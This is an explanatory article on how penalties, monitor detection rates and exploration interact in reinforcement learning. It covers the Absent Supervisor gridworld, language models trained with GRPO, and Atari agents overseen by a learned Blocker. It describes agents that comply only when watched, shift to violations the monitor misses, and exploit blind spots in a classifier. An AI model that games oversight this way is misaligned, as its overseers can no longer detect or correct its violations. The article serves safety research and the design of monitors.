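# Detection, penalties and performance in reinforcement-learning agents that explore unsafely

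## How penalties, detection and exploration interact

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers, and language models that write code and operate software tools. Some of the actions the program tries will break a safety rule. For example, a robot might drive into a wall, or a coding model might rewrite the test that its program had to pass. A common response is to subtract something from the reward whenever a supervisor notices. How well this works depends on how much reward the program gets from breaking the rule, how large the deduction is, and how often the supervisor applies it.

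*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard formulation, in which the agent, the program that learns, observes the state of its environment, selects an action and receives a reward. A policy maps states to actions. The agent learns by searching for the policy with the highest expected reward, usually summed over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below one. The sum over one episode is called the return.

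An agent has to try an action, or something like it, to learn what it yields. Trying actions for this purpose is called exploration. In the simplest scheme, ε-greedy, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. Language models explore by sampling their output from a probability distribution, so repeated attempts at the same task differ. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method for these models, relies on that variation. The model attempts each task several times; *hacktrace* (2026), a study of models that cheat on programming problems, used eight attempts per problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and, in its original version, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes attempts with positive scores more probable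 and those with negative scores less probable.

### Why exploration breaks rules

A violation here means an action or episode that breaks a stated safety rule, whether or not anyone detects it. Unsafe exploration means violations that the agent commits while trying actions in order to learn. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They argue that exploration involves actions whose consequences the agent does not yet understand, and that random exploration such as ε-greedy makes no attempt to avoid the dangerous ones. A bad action may only lose points in an Atari game, but it may crash a robot helicopter. They add that cleverer exploration could do more damage than random moves, because an agent that follows one bad plan for a long time can get further into trouble.

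Suppose an agent has twenty actions available at every step, one of them is forbidden, and ε is 0.05. Random choice alone then produces a violation on one step in 400, or about 250 over 100,000 steps. No penalty, however large, changes that number, because the random draw ignores the estimated values. Designers can lower ε as training goes on, but the agent then explores less.

An agent that starts without prior knowledge has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable, as García and Fernández (2014) note in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues call an outcome an exploration risk when it is both unfamiliar and undesirable, and say that only this type of risk can be eliminated with enough experience. That seems too optimistic for agents built on neural networks. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's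 Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found that such agents tend to return periodically to catastrophic states, even in toy problems, because a new policy avoids those states for long enough that the network forgets them.

### The condition for compliance

Exploration explains how an agent comes across a violation. Whether the agent goes on committing it is a matter of reward. Let R_v be the expected reward of the best violating behaviour, before any penalty, and R_c the expected reward of the best compliant behaviour. The difference G = R_v − R_c is the violation gain. A monitor, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, flags a share d of violations (the detection rate) and wrongly flags a share f of compliant behaviour (the false-positive rate). Each flag costs the agent a penalty λ. Violating then yields R_v − λd on average and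 complying yields R_c − λf. Complying is the better choice exactly when

λ(d − f) > G.

For example, a warehouse robot might earn 10 per shift on the permitted route and 11.5 by cutting through a closed area, so G is 1.5. If the monitor catches 60% of the crossings and wrongly flags 10% of the compliant shifts, the penalty λ must exceed 1.5 / (0.6 − 0.1) = 3 to make the permitted route more rewarding. At λ = 2, the expected reward is 11.5 − 1.2 = 10.3 for the shortcut and 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 for the permitted route, so a reward-maximising robot takes the shortcut. At λ = 4, the expected rewards are 9.1 and 9.6, so it takes the permitted route. If the monitor flagged compliant shifts as often as crossings, both routes would incur the same expected penalty, and no value of λ would deter the shortcut.

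*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) gives the special case of a perfect monitor (d = 1, f = 0), in which the penalty only has to exceed G. Shen calls this a statement about ideal optima. It identifies the behaviour that earns the most, which training may not reach.

The condition also assumes that all violations have the same detection rate, which is rarely true. Suppose the robot has another shortcut, worth 11, that the monitor catches only 10% of the time. At λ = 4 this shortcut yields 10.6, more than the permitted route, and because d equals f, no increase in λ will deter the robot from taking it. The penalty has moved the robot from a shortcut that the monitor usually catches to one that it usually misses. A designer therefore needs the inequality to hold for every violation the agent can reach, using the gain and detection rate specific to each.

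G also depends on the agent's ability. The reward in *hacktrace* is R − λψ, where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and ψ is a monitor's suspicion score between 0 and 1. An honest attempt that fails earns nothing. A cheating attempt that the monitor scores at 0.8 earns 0.2 when λ is 1. Cheating therefore still earns more on a problem that the model cannot yet solve honestly, even when the monitor is fairly confident that the model cheated.

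### Trading certainty against severity

Since λ and d enter as a product, raising the penalty looks like an easy substitute for improving the monitor. Economists worked out the same trade-off for criminal law. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If offenders are indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the product of the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. Police and courts cost money, so society would lose least by pushing the probability close to zero and raising the punishment to match. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the theory, give the same result for fines. Becker also reports that judges commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than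 severity, which in his model is true only if offenders like risk.

A reinforcement-learning agent fits the assumption of indifference to risk better than most people do, because its usual objective is an expected sum of rewards. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a paper on when an AI agent should ask a human for approval, proves a related theorem. If every unsafe policy has at least a probability η of committing a violation, then every optimal policy is safe once the penalty exceeds (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η), where c_ask and c_over are the per-step costs of asking and overseeing. With combined costs of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the required penalty is 20 for η = 0.5 and 1,000 for η = 0.01. Although η measures how often a violation occurs and d measures how often the monitor catches one, a larger penalty can compensate for a low value of either, provided that the agent finds an optimal policy.

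Finding it is where the trade breaks down. Becker does not require his offenders to have perfect knowledge, but the probability and the punishment do enter their decision before they act. People can read a statute or hear what happened to a neighbour. An agent that learns from reward alone has no such source, and the penalty affects its policy only after it has incurred one. (A language model can read a rule in its instructions, which may change how it starts out. The training update still follows the rewards that it receives.)

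Suppose one monitor has d = 0.5 and λ = 4, and another has d = 0.01 and λ = 200. Neither produces false positives, and both flag each violation independently of the others.

| | d = 0.5, λ = 4 | d = 0.01, λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty per violation | 2 | 2 |
| Average number of violations up to the first penalty | 2 | 100 |
| Violations needed for a 90% chance of at least one penalty | 4 | 230 |
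| Chance of 100 violations without one penalty | below 1 in 10³⁰ | 37% |
| Standard deviation of the penalty | 2 | about 20 |

The 37% is 0.99 to the power 100, the probability that an agent commits 100 violations without a penalty. Such an agent has collected the full gain each time, and nothing in its rewards indicates a problem. Its estimate of the value of violating is too high by 2, and every update so far has reinforced violating. The last row also matters after the first penalty. To estimate the average penalty with a standard error of half a point, an agent needs 16 violations under the frequent penalty and nearly 1,600 under the rare one.

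GRPO can turn this delay into a permanent error. Let G be 1, and take a group of eight attempts, of which four violate (reward 1 before penalties) and four comply (reward 0). With d = 0.01 and λ = 200, the monitor flags none of the four violations in 96% of such groups, and the update favours violating. In nearly all the other groups, the monitor flags one violation, which receives a reward of −199. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this into a score of about −2.6, which would be practically the same if λ were 2,000. The three unflagged violations in that group score slightly higher than the compliant attempts. Averaged over all groups, the scores of the four violating attempts add up to about +3.8, so training pushes towards violation although the expected penalty is twice the gain. With d = 0.5 and λ = 4, the same sum is about −1.1, and training pushes towards compliance. Versions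 of GRPO that omit the division push towards compliance on average when d = 0.01 and λ = 200, but 96 in 100 groups still push towards violation.

Agents can still learn from rare penalties. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) tested an agent designed for rare, severe losses on a simulated running robot, with a penalty applied at random once the robot passed a threshold. As the probability of the penalty fell from 0.1 to 0.03, the agent kept its failure rate very low and its reward high. However, this result came from a specialized algorithm, and 0.03 is still three times the rate in the example above. Lipton and colleagues trained a separate model to predict imminent catastrophe and subtracted its prediction from the learning target, so that the agent is penalized for getting close to the danger as well as for reaching it. For failures much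 rarer than these, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argued that any method that relies on plain sampling of episodes should fail to give the necessary guarantees.

### The cost of false alarms

False positives weaken the penalty's deterrent effect and also penalise behaviour the designer wants. Polinsky and Shavell describe both effects for courts. Mistaken convictions narrow the gap between the penalties that offenders and innocent people can expect. They also discourage people from taking up the activity at all, or lead them to take excessive precautions.

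False positives do more harm when penalties are larger. A false-positive rate of 0.5% reduces a compliant agent's expected reward by 0.02 per episode when the penalty λ is 4. When λ is 200, the reduction is 1, and if the detection probability d is 0.01, false positives also remove half of the deterrent. They probably affect exploration most, because a monitor is more likely to wrongly flag unfamiliar behaviour. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of an agent's routine compliant work and 20% of a new method that is also compliant and earns 0.5 more reward. At λ = 4, the expected penalties are 0.08 for the routine work and 0.8 for the new method. The new method therefore earns 0.22 less after penalties, so the agent keeps to its routine. If doing nothing is never flagged and the expected penalty for compliant work, λf, exceeds the task's reward, the best policy is to do nothing.

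### Violations, detected violations and performance

Judging a penalty requires knowing how many violations the agent commits, how many of them the monitor detects, and how well the agent does the intended task. The number of detected violations is roughly the number of violations times the detection rate d, and training can change either factor. For example, if an agent commits 200 violations in 1,000 episodes and the monitor catches half, there are 100 detections. If the agent then shifts to violations that the monitor catches one time in ten, a chart of detections alone would show an 80% improvement, from 100 to 20, even though the agent still commits 200 violations.

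The gap can be large in practice even when nobody has trained the agent against the monitor. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the permitted scope of a task when the goal lies outside it. An automatic check searches the agent's final submission for a secret string that the agent can obtain only by crossing the boundary. A separate judge that read the full records found 331 violating runs that the check had missed. In 46 of them, the string appears in a tool's output, which proves that the agent crossed the boundary, but the agent never submitted it. The other 285 are less certain because they rest on the judge's classification.

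Averages of true violations can also mislead. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) compared agents with closely matched average returns on a task with a rule against killing. An agent trained on a weighted sum of reward and violations killed twice in 12.1% of episodes and three times or more in 1.7%. An agent trained with a budget of one killing per episode exceeded it in 0.4% of episodes, and never by more than one. Under strict compliance, every method's return was about 16% below the unconstrained agent's. Some loss is expected from the definition of G, because a compliant agent gives up whatever return the violations earned, and the loss does not by itself mean that the agent does the intended job worse. For this reason, Shen checks the work done independently of the reward.

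### Penalising and restricting

Broadly, the remedies either change what the agent maximises or restrict the actions it can take while it learns. The first group includes penalties and the risk-sensitive objectives that Amodei and colleagues discuss, which give extra weight to the worst outcomes. It also includes constrained Markov decision processes, which replace the fixed penalty weight λ with a limit on expected cost. The same paper by Amodei and colleagues gives an example of the second group, in which engineers program a helicopter with a fixed climbing manoeuvre that overrides the learned policy near the ground. Restricting actions this way works when there are few dangers and the designers know them all beforehand.

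García and Fernández's method restricts exploration more flexibly. The agent starts with a safe but mediocre policy and adds small random variations to it. When it reaches a state unlike any in its memory, it switches back to the safe policy. The size of the variations determines the risk. Without any variation, the helicopter never crashes, but its flying doesn't improve either.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) replaces the penalty with a strict priority on avoiding violations. Its agent estimates future reward and future violations separately, narrows its options to the actions with the fewest expected violations, and then picks the most rewarding of those. A higher reward therefore can't make it choose an action with more expected violations. But the agent still has to learn which actions lead to violations, and if the monitor misses most of them, its estimate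 will be wrong. Blocking, in which an overseer stops an action before it takes effect, also depends on detection. If the agent loses nothing when blocked and can still take the compliant route, trying the violation is worth (1 − d)G on average, which is positive unless the overseer catches every attempt.

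## The Absent Supervisor gridworld, where the penalty applies only under observation

The condition for compliance assumed that the agent cannot tell in advance which violations the monitor will catch. An agent that can tell can comply only while it is being watched. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind published a small maze that tests for this behaviour.

### Routes and rewards

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces a set of simple environments, each of which isolates one safety problem. A gridworld is a board of cells on which the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. In Absent Supervisor, the agent has to get from a starting cell to a goal. The short route crosses a yellow tile, and the long route goes around it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and loses 1 point for every step.

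At the start of each episode, there is a 50% chance that a supervisor is present. Stepping on the yellow tile brings a penalty of 30 only when the supervisor is present, and the agent can see on the board whether it is. Leike and colleagues compare the problem to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

The designers want the agent to take the long route every time, so stepping on the yellow tile counts as a violation. They score the agent on a second measure that it never receives, which subtracts the 30-point penalty whether or not the supervisor is there. Later work calls this measure hidden reward and the one the agent receives observed reward. Hidden reward combines safety with task performance, but both routes reach the goal, so complying adds only a few steps.

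Those extra steps are the violation gain G. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put the highest attainable hidden reward at roughly 40. Since the goal earns 50, the long route must take about ten steps, and the shortcut can save only some of them. The figures below assume it saves four, which fits the paper's measured scores.

| Policy | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Violations per 100 episodes | Detected violations |
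|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the long route | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut only when the supervisor is absent | 42 | 27 | 50 | 0 |
| Always the shortcut | 29 | 14 | 100 | 50 |

If the agent could not see the supervisor, it could not follow the policy in the middle row. The shortcut would then carry an expected penalty of 0.5 × 30 = 15 for a gain of 4, so the long route would be better by 11 points. A visible supervisor splits the task into two, with a detection rate of 100% in half of the episodes and 0% in the other half. The average is still 50%, but the agent now gets the most reward by learning a different behaviour for each half. A larger penalty would not help, because it would never apply in the unsupervised episodes.

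### What the 2017 agents learned

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms that were recent at the time, Rainbow and A2C. Rainbow estimates the value of each action and explores with ε-greedy. The researchers lowered its ε from 1 to 0.01 over the first 900,000 steps. A2C adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly. They trained each algorithm for one million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs to reduce noise.

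Both algorithms earned a high observed reward and took the short path when the supervisor was absent. Leike and colleagues had expected this because neither algorithm has a mechanism to prevent it. The agents had learned the task well, and the reward favours the policy in the middle row. Judged only by detected violations, the penalty would appear completely successful.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests a possible remedy, which it does not test, in which the supervisor makes randomised inspections. The idea comes from Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison design in which inmates always feel watched. The supervisor's presence in the maze is already random, but under an inspection scheme the agent would have to choose its route before learning whether the supervisor was present. With a penalty of 30 and a saving of four steps, inspecting one episode in seven would be enough, because the expected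 penalty of about 4.3 would exceed the saving.

Inspections lose their effect if the agent can predict them well enough. Suppose that the supervisor is present half the time and that some feature of the board matches the supervisor's status with probability q. When the feature suggests absence, the agent still faces a penalty with probability 1 − q. The shortcut has the higher expected return if 30(1 − q) is less than 4, that is, if q exceeds about 87%. Raising the penalty to 120 would move the threshold to about 97%. Hiding the supervisor from the agent may therefore not be enough, and Leike and colleagues mention that observations unavoidably contain correlates of supervision.

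They also propose penalising the mutual information between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence, which measures how much one reveals about the other. In the table, behaving differently when unobserved earns only 2 points more per episode than always taking the long route, so a modest penalty might remove the incentive. However, an agent that always takes the shortcut also has zero mutual information, so only the ordinary penalty of 30 discourages that policy.

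### Language models in the same maze

Çağatan and Zhao turned the gridworlds into text. At each step the model received the board as characters, the symbol for its position, the four possible moves and its most recent moves. The prompt did not state the goal or the rewards, or explain the yellow tile or the supervisor. Four models from 2025, with no training on the task, each played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps, spread over five random seeds.

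| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Unpunished entries to the tile per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 | 0.41 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 | 5.39 | 57 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 | 45 |

The last column follows from the other two, because the two rewards differ by 30 for every unpunished entry. According to Çağatan and Zhao, all four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. The scores are consistent with this. GPT-5-mini's 28.09 and 13.39 are close to the 29 and 14 that an agent would get by always taking the shortcut, whereas an agent that adapted to the supervisor would have an observed reward of about 42.

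Çağatan and Zhao describe results like these as specification gaming, where a model exploits a reward that fails to capture the designer's intention. That term seems too strong for this maze. The models had no information that the tile was forbidden and received no reward from which they could learn it, so they took the direct route to the goal.

To check whether missing information explained such failures, they used a different gridworld, in which a boat is supposed to complete laps of a track. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48 without the instruction. Missing information therefore explained only part of that failure.

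They then trained smaller models on the maze with GRPO, using groups of four attempts. These were Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The largest has about 6% as many parameters as the Qwen3 models in the table. Before training, all four scored close to the minimum. The 1.5B model, for instance, averaged −50 on every seed, which is the score for using all 50 steps without reaching the goal.

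Training raised the observed reward, but the hidden reward stayed well below it. The hidden reward remained near zero for the 1.5B and 3B models. Two of the three 7B runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10, and the third stalled. The 14B model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25, although Çağatan and Zhao had to stop that run before it converged because of its cost.

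They attribute the failure to the models' early competence. A language model can read the board and head for the goal, so it soon finds the shortcut. Within a GRPO group, an attempt that takes the shortcut usually earns more reward than one that wanders, so training makes the shortcut more probable before the model has tried the safe route. Training can't directly reinforce the safe route if it never appears in a group.

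Four attempts to widen the exploration or sharpen the training signal made no lasting difference:

- They switched to GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps taken from the same position.
- They added a prompt that encouraged the model to explore. This delayed the shortcut, but the model settled on it once it had found it.
- They extended the model's record of its own moves from two steps to ten.
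- They rewarded randomness in the model's output. A small bonus had no effect, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent.

This account may well hold for the smaller models, although "competence" is an odd word for models that at first almost never reached the goal. It can't fully explain the 14B model's behavior. An agent that always takes the shortcut pays the penalty in half of its episodes, so its observed reward averages less than 50 − 15 = 35. To average 40, the model must have taken the long route in some supervised episodes. Its scores of 40 and 25 are close to the 42 and 27 of an agent that takes the shortcut only when unobserved. The model most likely found the safe route and learned to use it only under supervision. Better exploration would not have corrected this, since no other policy earns more observed reward.

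The difference between observed and hidden reward is 15 points whether an agent ignores the supervisor or adapts to it, because both kinds of agent take the shortcut in every unsupervised episode. Only the number of violations in supervised episodes distinguishes the two behaviours.

### Recording an unobserved step as missing data

In the original maze, the training data records a penalty of zero when the agent takes the shortcut unobserved, although the designers' hidden reward subtracts 30 for the same step. An agent that learns from this data estimates a penalty of 30 when the supervisor is present and 0 when the supervisor is absent. The designers could instead record the unobserved penalty as unknown. The agent's only evidence about the penalty would then come from supervised episodes. If it assumed that the penalty doesn't depend on the supervisor, it would expect to lose 30 in both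 cases and always take the long route.

Monitored Markov decision processes give this idea a formal basis. In the version that Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) use in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, the environment produces a reward at every step, and a separate process, the monitor, determines what the agent sees of it. The agent receives either the true reward or a signal that means "unobservable", which differs from a reward of zero. Its goal is still to maximise the sum of the true rewards, including those it never sees, plus any rewards or costs that come from the monitor itself. (The difference from the better-known partially observable Markov decision process, as *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) explains, is that there the agent has an incomplete view of the state of the environment, whereas here the reward may be hidden.)

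*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves. The agent stops seeing rewards, but its task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. In this framework, the supervisor's presence in Absent Supervisor belongs to the monitor, and the yellow tile belongs to the environment. The true reward depends only on the environment and the agent's action in it, so the true penalty for stepping on the tile is the same in every episode.

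The convergence of Parisi and colleagues' exploration method to an optimal policy depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it either shows the true reward or hides it. The original maze breaks this rule by showing a penalty of zero where the designers would apply one of 30, so someone has to mark the unsupervised steps as unobserved before training. That is possible only if the developers know which steps the supervisor could see. The second assumption is that the agent can observe every reward repeatedly under some circumstances. The agent must also be able to keep reaching every situation.

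If the supervisor never sees a particular action, the agent has no feedback on that action to carry over. Many exploration methods start from an optimistic estimate and correct it when the reward arrives. Parisi and colleagues show that this correction fails when the reward stays hidden. In their example, a corridor has a small coin nearby and a large coin further away. The agent sees a coin's value only after pressing a button, which reduces its reward. An optimistic agent keeps taking the nearby coin because no observation ever corrects its estimate.

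Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm makes the opposite assumption. It first tries hard to observe every reward, then assigns the lowest possible value to any it has never seen. The agent is therefore cautious about violations that no supervisor could detect, but it also gives up harmless, rewarding actions for which it has no feedback, so gaps in supervision reduce task performance.

*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) tested a related method on the Absent Supervisor maze. The agent learns from a supervisor, the "parent", who chooses between two possible actions or two recorded clips of the agent's behaviour. Training directly raises the probability of the action the parent preferred. The parent expresses no preference about unobserved actions, so they do not enter the training data.

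Frye and Feige took an agent that had already learned to walk through ordinary mazes, gave it 50 answers from a programmed parent in the supervised maze, and then removed the supervisor. The agent's preferred route never crossed the yellow tile in 100 repetitions. The policy also remained optimal in 96 of them, while in the other four the agent ran into a wall. The penalty in this version was 10 instead of 30, but it affected only the parent's answers.

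Zero violations in 100 is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3%. The result also depends on how similar the two mazes look to the agent. The four failures show that changing the board's appearance can disrupt the agent's behaviour, even though the rules of movement are the same. Because the agent was not trained in the unsupervised maze, the experiment does not test whether its habit would survive rewards that favour the shortcut.

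### Filtering out experience that would teach the shortcut

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) did expose their agent to those rewards. Their method does not need labels for the unsupervised steps. It first trains the agent in a version of the maze where the supervisor is always present, and fits a model that predicts the reward of each action. This model therefore predicts a penalty on the yellow tile. In the full maze, taking the shortcut unobserved brings no penalty, so the reward the agent receives differs from the prediction, which triggers a check.

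To check a new experience, the method trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the experience and one without it. It then scores both policies with the agent's current reward model and value estimates, and accepts the experience only if including it does not reduce the score. Here, the copy that learned from the unpunished step uses the tile more often and scores lower, so the method discards the experience and restarts the episode.

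Over ten random seeds, the agent's hidden reward ended up close to that of a comparison agent trained directly on the hidden reward, and in this maze it reached that level faster. The same learning algorithm without the filter learned to exploit the unsupervised episodes. Opryshko and colleagues also removed the filter and trained the agent on the predictions of the initial reward model, which they no longer updated. This simpler approach matched the comparison agent in five of their seven tasks, but in Absent Supervisor the agent went back to exploiting the reward and its hidden reward fell sharply.

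The method's proven guarantee depends on how accurately policies are scored. If the score of every relevant policy is within ε of its true value, the method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The proof does not establish that ε is small. If the reward model has already learned to assign high reward to a violation, the filter will accept it.

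In a separate gridworld about moving a box, they compared penalising suspicious experiences with discarding them. Keeping the experiences but replacing their rewards with a large punishment worked less well. The punished examples accumulated in the agent's memory and discouraged the violation both in the agent and in the copies that the method trains for its checks. The two copies then behaved too similarly for the check to identify harmful experiences reliably.

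The method needs initial data without violations, which in this maze means a period of constant supervision. In the box-moving gridworld, an agent without that period did no better than one without the filter. The scoring for Absent Supervisor also used the true rules of the maze, and the researchers tried a learned substitute only in the box-moving gridworld. On simulated robots, the checks made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

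A simpler alternative would be to penalise the agent for straying from the policy it learned under constant supervision. Opryshko and colleagues examined whether any strength of that penalty would rank the desired policy above both the initial policy and the exploiting one. For Absent Supervisor, a suitable strength existed on all ten seeds when the probability of choosing an action rose smoothly with its estimated value. With ε-greedy policies, it existed on only four or five of the ten, depending on how they measured the distance between policies. The penalty mostly failed in the other three gridworlds, so the more complex method is easier to justify there than in Absent Supervisor.

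### Violations committed while learning

Opryshko and colleagues' method discards an experience only after the agent has acted. It leaves the agent's exploration unchanged, so the agent can still step on the yellow tile at random. The method only stops the agent from learning that the step increases its reward.

Another of the 2017 gridworlds measures this danger of exploration. The agent has to cross an island without entering the water, and the episode ends if it does. Leike and colleagues gave the agent its distance from the water at each step. A2C and Rainbow both learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times, because neither algorithm can use the distance as a constraint.

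Frye and Feige used the same island to compare feedback before an action with feedback after it. In unfamiliar surroundings, their agent can pause, propose two moves and let the parent choose one or reject both. They trained agents 1,000 times with each method and counted how often the agent fell into the water before it learned the optimal policy. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent fell in about 2,300 times on average. An agent that received the parent's preferences only afterwards fell in 47 times and needed 51 answers. The most cautious version, which nearly always asked first in places it did not know well, fell in 0.6 times and needed 49 answers. Asking before the move thus reduced accidents by a factor of nearly 80 with almost the same amount of feedback.

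The programmed parent had access to the exact value of every move and never made a mistake. Frye and Feige write that more realistic tests should drop this assumption, since a human parent would sometimes approve the step into the water.

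## Atari agents with a human overseer, where unsafe actions are blocked or penalised

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had people watch agents learn to play Atari games and block their dangerous moves, a job that Frye and Feige gave to a programmed parent. An agent needs millions of frames to learn even a simple game, which is more than a person can watch, so they trained a classifier to imitate the person and take over.

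### From a person to a classifier

Human-intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), as Saunders and colleagues call their method, has three stages:

1. An untrained agent starts playing a slowed-down version of the game. At every step, the overseer sees the screen and the action the agent proposes. If the action is dangerous, the overseer sends a safe one to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the game's reward. This stage lasts about four and a half hours. The system stores every screen and proposed action, with a label for whether the overseer blocked it.
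2. With the game paused, a neural network called the Blocker learns to predict the overseer's decisions. The researchers choose how suspicious an action must look before the Blocker stops it. They set this threshold to avoid missing any violation, at the cost of some false positives.
3. The Blocker replaces the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, at full speed. It never stops overseeing the agent.

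Saunders and colleagues call the violations catastrophes, meaning actions that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Atari games have no such actions, so they chose one kind for each game:

- In Pong, the agent moves its paddle close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, the agent shoots the barriers that protect it.
- In Road Runner, the agent loses a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote that chases it.

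An overseer can prevent each of these dangers at the last moment without being skilled at the game. Many other dangers require more foresight. When an agent loses a point in Pong, for example, it may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier.

### Penalties with and without blocking

The experiment compared HIRL with an agent that had no oversight and with one that was penalised for violations but, after an initial period in which a person blocked them, was free to commit them. Saunders and colleagues plot cumulative violations as curves. The figures below for the first two conditions are the top of each chart's scale, so the actual totals may be somewhat lower.

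| Game | No oversight | Penalty only | Penalty and blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 800,000 | 80 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,000,000 | 180,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | 60,000 | 14,000 | About 1/50 of the number without oversight |

The penalty alone cut violations by a factor of about 10,000 in Pong, but only by about five in Space Invaders and four in Road Runner. In Space Invaders the penalty could only be weak, because the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1. In the other two games, the penalty was larger than the highest return any agent had achieved, by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 in Road Runner. The penalty-only agents still never stopped committing violations that the monitor caught, even though each one lost them more reward than it could gain.

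HIRL agents also improved faster and reached a higher average reward than the penalty-only agents. However, those averages seem to include the penalties, since the reward chart for Space Invaders goes down to −400 and the game itself never subtracts points. Part of the difference therefore reflects the penalties rather than worse play. Blocking did not prevent the HIRL agent from mastering Pong, but the charts do not isolate the effect of blocking on performance.

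### Why penalised agents return to violations

The penalty-only agents could not avoid violations entirely, because an agent learns from a penalty only after incurring it. They also began committing violations again later, which Saunders and colleagues attribute to the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had described.

To test this explanation, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained HIRL agent in Pong proposed a violation, which the Blocker then stopped. They varied whether the agent sampled its actions from its policy's probabilities and whether it was still learning.

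| Attempted violations per 100 episodes | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Always the most probable action | 7.9 | 0 |

Random choice was not the main cause of the attempts in the first column, because removing it increased them. They fell only when learning stopped. During continued training, the probability the agent assigned to a forbidden action ranged from one in a billion to 0.3. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), the paper's first author says that the cycle of forgetting and relearning repeats for as long as training continues.

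The Blocker avoids this cycle because it does not change after its own training. The agent still forgets, as its 1.2 attempts per 100 episodes show, so the developers cannot safely switch the Blocker off while the agent is learning.

### Where the Blocker failed

In Road Runner, dying at the right moment sends the agent back to an earlier part of the first level. It earns more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. The violation gain G is therefore positive for an agent that has not mastered the second level.

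The first version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames, but the death rate then rose almost to the level without oversight. The agent had found a way to die in a part of the screen that probably looked too different from the Blocker's training examples. In HIRL, the Blocker triggers both the block and the penalty, so a death that it fails to recognise is neither blocked nor penalised. The agent keeps the extra points, and training reinforces the behaviour. A larger penalty would have made no difference, as in the unsupervised episodes of Absent Supervisor.

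Human error contributed to the failure. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames and then retrained the Blocker. Deaths continued, but the average rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

A Blocker can stop an agent that seeks out violations if the violations are easy to recognise. Saunders and colleagues tested the Pong Blocker on an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker stopped every attempt. Violations in Pong all look much the same, with the paddle near the bottom of the screen, but an agent can die in Road Runner in many different ways.

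### The cost of human labour

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time by multiplying the seconds a person needs for each observation, the number of observations per violation, and the number of violations the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, this gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The number of frames the overseer must watch per attempted violation depends on how often the agent attempts one. It rose to about 100,000 after the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone. Starting with an agent this careful, the overseer would have needed 110 days without a break to collect the same 120 examples. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. The paper's estimate for watching those frames is a year or more, but at the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame,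 it would take about two and a half years.

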